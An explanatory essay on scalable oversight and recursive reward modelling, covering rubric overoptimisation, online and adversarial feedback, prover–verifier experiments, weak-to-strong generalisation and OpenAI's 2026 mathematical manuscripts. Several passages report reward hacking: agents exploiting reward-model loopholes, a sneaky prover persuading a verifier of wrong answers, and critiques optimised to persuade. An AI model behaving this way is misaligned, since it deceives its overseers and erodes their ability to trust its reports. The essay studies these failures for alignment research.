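Suppose that a much better assistant always recognises nine out of ten types of hidden flaw, but never the tenth. Training eliminates the nine types, while the tenth spreads as before. Because the tenth type starts in 0.1% of answers instead of 1%, the decline comes about 22 rounds later. After 60 rounds, 53% of the answers have a hidden flaw. The assistant would have looked excellent in any test on the original answers because it caught 90% of their flaws.

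Related models tend to share blind spots, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides some evidence from clinical consultations of how this affects training. Training a model on a rubric raised its score on the criteria it was trained on but lowered its performance on criteria the researchers had held back. Two judges from different model families, which saw no rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training grader also found a decline, but a smaller one.

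The judges disagreed more after training. Before training, the grader's family passed an answer and an outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected it on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half. The agent had apparently moved towards answers that the grader's family was prone to accept. An assistant from that family would therefore look more reliable before training than it proved to be afterwards.

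A more capable assistant may miss fewer flaws but still miss the same kinds. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak grader made about seven times as many errors in the model's favour as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from limits of rubric grading in general. However, both graders came from OpenAI, and another OpenAI model described the errors for classification, so the similarity may partly reflect a common origin.

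Assistants also learn from approval, and the user can't always tell whether a critique is valid. An assistant might learn to make objections that are easy to believe, for the same reason that the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to make convincing arguments. If the user doesn't notice, the next level will start from critiques optimised to persuade.

### Correcting the judge during training

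Leike and colleagues propose several defences. The best supported is *online feedback*, which means continuing to collect feedback while the agent trains, as in the backflip experiment. The Atari agent could exploit its reward model so thoroughly because nobody corrected the loopholes it found. Ordinary reward modelling with continuing feedback had worked in many of the same games. In Wang and colleagues' work on critiques, the model that scored critiques kept learning as the reward model's style changed, and the results were comparable to those from using human critiques for all the training data.

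Online feedback can't correct people's own mistakes. If the judges in the passage experiment had supplied fresh feedback after training, they would have approved about two thirds of the wrong answers, and the next round of training would have reinforced those answers. The feedback then has to come from someone with more time, better tools or an assistant that catches what the judges miss.

*Adversarial training* is meant to expose loopholes before the agent finds them. One agent searches for outcomes that the reward model scores too highly, the user reviews them, and the corrected judgements go into the training data. Leike and colleagues hoped this would work because, in 2018, training on deliberately misleading inputs was the most effective known defence for image classifiers. They also warned that it might require more human feedback than developers could afford. The user still has to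 recognise each outcome as bad, so the method works best for flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm.

A reward model could also estimate its own uncertainty and query the user about unfamiliar outcomes, or the agent could act more cautiously when the estimate is high. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree, and *RubricArmor* lists such ensembles among the common methods for limiting overoptimisation. Leike and colleagues considered the uncertainty estimates of 2018 too poor to handle unfamiliar situations reliably. As with voting, this method also misses mistakes that all the models share, and reward models trained on the same people's judgements will share those people's mistakes.

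Developers can at least try to stop training before the model gets worse. With the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, performance on an outside medical test peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The grader's own score did not reveal the decline. The researchers found a warning sign by having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rose and levelled off in step with the panel's scores, and peaked within 100 steps of them. But the panel was applying the same rubric, so the signal shows when a model has stopped getting better at meeting the criteria and reveals little about anything the criteria leave out.

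## Have agents been trained on tasks that their users cannot solve?

Agents have been trained on tasks that their users cannot solve but whose results they can judge. For example, researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips that they couldn't have demonstrated themselves. It is less clear whether anyone has trained an agent on tasks whose results the user can't judge alone, which are the tasks recursive reward modelling is meant for. AI systems do attempt such tasks now. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts on open mathematical problems, some of which experts tried to read and could not follow.

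An agent's abilities are evidence about recursive reward modelling only if we know where its reward came from during training. The reward may come from a program that checks results, or from a reward model that was trained on easier tasks and has to generalise to harder ones. Recursive reward modelling instead uses the judgements of people who evaluate the agent with help from AI assistants.

### Rewards from a program

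Developers can check an agent's answer to a maths problem against an answer key, but only if someone has already solved the problem. An agent can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still receive the full reward. Developers can check code by running tests, which often take less skill to write than the program itself, but an agent can learn to pass the tests without doing what the user wanted.

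A formal proof can be checked without an answer key or test cases. The agent writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The agent can therefore be given a statement that nobody knows how to prove, as long as someone can write the statement down.

*OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* describes an early system that used such checks. A language model searched for Lean proofs, and each new proof became training data that helped it prove harder statements. This procedure is called *expert iteration*. The model eventually solved a variety of problems from school competitions, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

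Suppose there are 1,000 statements and the model first proves the easiest 200. After training on those proofs it can prove 300, and after training on the 300 it can prove 380. This resembles the progression in recursive reward modelling, except that the judge never changes. Lean checks every proof by the same rules, without help from earlier agents. Mistakes at one level can't affect the checking at the next, so *a* would be zero in the toy model of growing errors. The success of expert iteration therefore isn't evidence that a chain of learned judges would remain reliable.

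Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which is harder to check automatically. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said that IMO problems were too difficult for AI to solve in real time. He added, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* explains this as a reference to checking long proofs during reinforcement learning. A month later, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's IMO problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language without software tools. Three former medallists graded the proofs.

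OpenAI's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). They said the model had received very little training specific to the olympiad, but gave no technical details. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that, for its own model, it used reinforcement learning with more "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". In these accounts, neither company says whether a program, a person or another model judged the proofs during training.

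### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The same uncertainty applies to a much larger set of results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Many came with Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof.

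The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the problems have a claimed full or partial solution. An average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most came from a single prompt to produce a full solution even if the problem was open, according to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*.

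Progress before the release was fast. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's usual prices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a newer model, which had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company also credited this model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. It had announced that solution on 8 September, 11 days after training began.

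None of this shows how OpenAI trained the model. The October manuscripts came from an evaluation, so the open problems they address may not have been training tasks. The model may have learned from problems with known answers, formal proofs, other models' verdicts, or some mixture of these. OpenAI did not describe the training in its announcement of the release.

What the release is evidence for depends on how the model was trained. If it trained only on problems that people had already solved, its success on open ones would be a remarkable case of easy-to-hard generalisation. If it also trained on formal statements that nobody had proved, mechanical checks would explain much of that success. The release would support recursive reward modelling only if people had used AI assistants to judge the training tasks, which the announcement doesn't mention.

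The Lean proofs don't show whether Lean provided the reward during training, because Lean checked work that was already finished. In the August work, the model formalised its arguments only after people had used it to write them up as manuscripts. For Navier–Stokes, the model spent about 88 hours on the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

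### How the manuscripts have held up

Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. All three were among the results without Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

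The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. The share of flawed manuscripts could be much higher, since hardly anyone had time to read them before those corrections. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about those that Lean hasn't checked, which make up more than half of the proofs.

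Reading them is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own speciality. According to Infobae, only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification. Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

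Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, about a high-profile result and was told it was "a serious hallucination", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol played much the same role as an assistant in recursive reward modelling, where an earlier model helps people judge a newer one. If the result is right, a user who followed this advice in training would have penalised the newer model for a real discovery. Someone who can't follow the proof has no easy way to tell whether the advice was good.

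### Correct work that people can't follow

Training for correctness alone can make an agent's work harder to judge. Leike described an OpenAI experiment on this in his July 2024 talk, using grade-school maths problems with known answers. It involved three models:

- An *honest prover* tried to solve each problem correctly and convince a verifier that its solution was right.
- A *sneaky prover* tried to reach a wrong answer and convince the verifier that it was right.
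- The *verifier*, a smaller model, tried to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The verifier saw one prover's solution at a time, without knowing which prover wrote it. The two provers never answered each other, so this was not a debate. OpenAI gave people 45 seconds to judge the solutions. Over successive rounds of training, people became more accurate and needed less time. When OpenAI trained only the honest prover and rewarded it just for being correct, people became less accurate.

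The honest prover wrote clearer solutions but solved far fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training. Leike thought the mistake was making the model write all its thinking in a form the small verifier could check. He suggested letting it think freely first and then write a readable solution, but OpenAI hadn't tried this.

The experiment used small models and easy problems, so it can't explain why so many of the 2026 manuscripts are hard to read. But it shows that rewarding an agent for correct answers, however accurately, doesn't teach it to produce work that people can check. This is a problem if the user later wants to judge something the program can't.

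### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check whether that statement matches the claim in the manuscript. This usually takes much less work than checking the proof. The document on the ten August results is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and check only the formal statements and the definitions they use.

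The proof in the manuscript may also differ from the one that Lean checked, as appears to have happened with Navier–Stokes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who studied the paper because Lean had certified the result were therefore studying a proof that Lean hadn't checked.

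A correct proof can also establish less than its description suggests. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins modern particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. The company gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

They later published the manuscript and their assessments. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, describes these assessments as mainly checking that the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language. The post also disputes what the results mean for physics. OpenAI had described one part as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of elementary particles, but the post objects that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. This is one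 critic's reading of a very long document, but Lean can't settle the objection because it concerns what the construction means.

OpenAI also claimed that day to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. The company published the proof with a formal version in Lean, but experts still had to establish what it meant. According to Inc. Russia, three leading complexity theorists agreed to examine it, including two who had helped develop the hypothesis in 1999.

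Someone also has to choose which statements are worth proving. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the questions in the October release itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when asked. A model that invents its own statements could produce endless material for training with Lean, but Lean doesn't measure whether they are interesting.

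Recursive reward modelling could help with these remaining judgements. An assistant might explain a formal definition, or construct an example that satisfies the formal statement but not the user's intended claim. If the example is simple, the user could check it without reading the proof.

### Generalising from easier tasks

Users can also train an agent only on tasks they can judge and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. Sun and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024 by training reward models on easy mathematics problems and using them to score solutions to harder ones. The reward model has to generalise to the harder problems, but nobody has to label them, because the agent can attempt them and learn from the reward model's scores.

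A reward model trained on easy problems can work on hard ones if good solutions to both have enough in common. A model that has learned to detect a lost minus sign in a short calculation might also detect one in a long calculation. It is less likely to detect mistakes that never occur in the easy problems, such as rearranging an infinite sum in a way that changes its value.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question in 2023. Instead of moving from easy tasks to hard ones, they used a weak model to supervise a strong one. Leike summarised the procedure in his talk:

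1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on half of the data with correct labels.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Compare the student with the supervisor and with a model of the student's size that learned from correct labels.

The last model is the ceiling, because it shows what the student could have done with perfect supervision. The result can be expressed as the share of the gap that the student recovers:

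share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. If it had copied the supervisor perfectly, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of it.

A student can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in earlier training. The supervisor's imperfect labels may be enough for the student to identify the task, which it can then do using what it learned earlier. But, as with imitation, the student can also learn any mistake that its supervisor makes consistently.

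On a range of language tasks, the students outperformed their supervisors, even when the students were about four orders of magnitude larger. Leike called these results very promising, but he cared more about reward modelling. The results there were disappointing, because the students barely outperformed their supervisors and using a larger student made little difference.

This failure bears directly on the hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, which depends on the reward model generalising. Leike took it as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will stop scaling once people become the weak supervisors. Strong models would then do much worse than they could, because human feedback wouldn't bring out everything the models know. He also noted that people differ from small models, so the experiment supports this conclusion only by analogy. A small model may mislabel an answer because it doesn't understand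 the language, while a person may understand every sentence and miss one false citation.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no outside labels. The model labels the examples itself, and the method searches for labels that are consistent with one another, then trains the model on them. This avoids copying a weak supervisor's mistakes. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and a model can't learn a user's personal preferences by making its own labels consistent. The approach is best suited to concepts the model already understands.

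### Why Leike wants evaluation as well

Suppose an agent has learned from feedback on short programs and now writes a large one. It may have learned to write secure code, or to write code in which a reviewer won't notice a problem. The two behaviours could look identical on short programs that the reviewer can check fully. If nobody can evaluate the large program, there is no way to tell which behaviour carried over to it.

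Leike jokingly called the most extreme version of this approach "RLHF YOLO", in which developers collect some human feedback and then hope for the best. He doubted it would work but wanted to test it. He found it difficult to say how to measure success on tasks without known answers. Testing the agent's work by running it is sometimes too dangerous, and developers will at some point have no better experts to hire.

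He suggested that developers instead plant flaws in an agent's answers, as in the CriticGPT study, and test whether a judge prefers the originals. The planted flaws have to resemble natural ones, which is difficult. He also suggested training a model to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible, and seeing how many the judge misses.

Assistance and generalisation can also work together. Suppose again that the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, but that reward models recover only 20% of the gap. The student then reaches 66%. If AI assistants raise the supervisor's accuracy to 80% and the student recovers 20% of the remaining gap, it reaches 82%. Generalisation adds only 2 points in the second case, but it requires no further human effort. Leike also proposed adding AI assistants and generalisation to ordinary human evaluation, and measuring how well each one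 does.

### Has anyone used assisted human judges?

In the tests described so far, AI assistants helped human judges, but none of the tests went on to train an agent on work that the judges couldn't assess alone. DeepSeekMath-V2 came closest, because experts saw reports from an AI checker before scoring proofs for training, but they could also have judged those proofs without it. A developer may have gone further without publishing the details. OpenAI, for example, has not described how it trained its mathematical models, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

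There was also no clear sign in 2024 that assistance improved the judgements enough to justify using it. OpenAI tested whether its bug-finding critic helped people tell correct programs from incorrect ones. The researchers knew which programs passed their tests, but the participants could neither run the code nor write tests. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a critic based on a better model would help more.

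In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians who had solved the problems but not published the solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI used exchanges between its internal model and ChatGPT, partly to check the proofs. After feedback from experts, the company thought that at least five attempts were probably correct, but an attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

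In First Proof, help from another AI system did not prevent a confident mistake, even though expert mathematicians were available to find it afterwards. If the same verdict had been used as a reward, the model would have learned from a false proof. But First Proof tested what the model could already do, so it doesn't show what happens when such verdicts become rewards.

Mechanical checks may also have reduced the incentive to try recursive reward modelling. A developer who can use Lean or a large set of tests has little reason to pay people to judge proofs or programs with help from AI assistants. Mathematics and coding can therefore keep advancing rapidly without producing evidence about whether the method works. It has most to offer in areas where no program can check the result, which are also where researchers find it hardest to show that it worked.

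### Research with and without a measure

Research, which Leike and colleagues used as an example in 2018, is a good test because a program can check only some of the work. It can measure whether a new training method raises a model's test score, but whether the experiment answers an interesting question, or the conclusion follows from the data, is a matter of judgement.

Leike considers alignment research the most important case, and he acknowledged in his talk that it often has no known right answers. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* says that progress depends on having a basic system that works at least slightly and a measure that shows whether a change improves it. The essay proposes training research assistants on the preferences of alignment researchers, much as OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the preferences of its contractors. Leike expects that optimising any such measure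 too much will produce research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, though he thinks an imperfect measure can still be useful for a while.

Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that agents do much better at research when success can be measured. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that agents had mitigated ten alignment failures, all of which the researchers could measure.

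The difference makes sense if agents need a way to measure their progress. An agent that tries to reduce a measurable failure can change something, rerun the test and keep the change if the result improves. It can repeat this hundreds of times without asking anyone. An agent with an open-ended question has no such measure. It has to decide which experiment would be informative and when the evidence is strong enough, and it may not find out that it chose badly until an expert reads the finished paper.

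But the two studies only weakly support this explanation. They asked different questions and set different standards for success, so any other difference between them could also explain the results. Open-ended projects may be harder whether or not anyone can measure their progress. The July result rests on only two projects, and the original authors, who knew their subjects well, may have preferred their own approach. An agent can also improve a measure without fixing the underlying problem, so even ten successful mitigations may be less impressive than they look.

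Most of the mathematical results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof, but Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. If he is right, the model can do good work on many problems without a program to check it. It may have learned to do so from other problems that a program could check. Mathematics is unusually favourable to this kind of transfer, because valid steps follow the same logic in solved and unsolved problems. By contrast, a good choice of experiment in one field may be a poor guide to a good choice in another.
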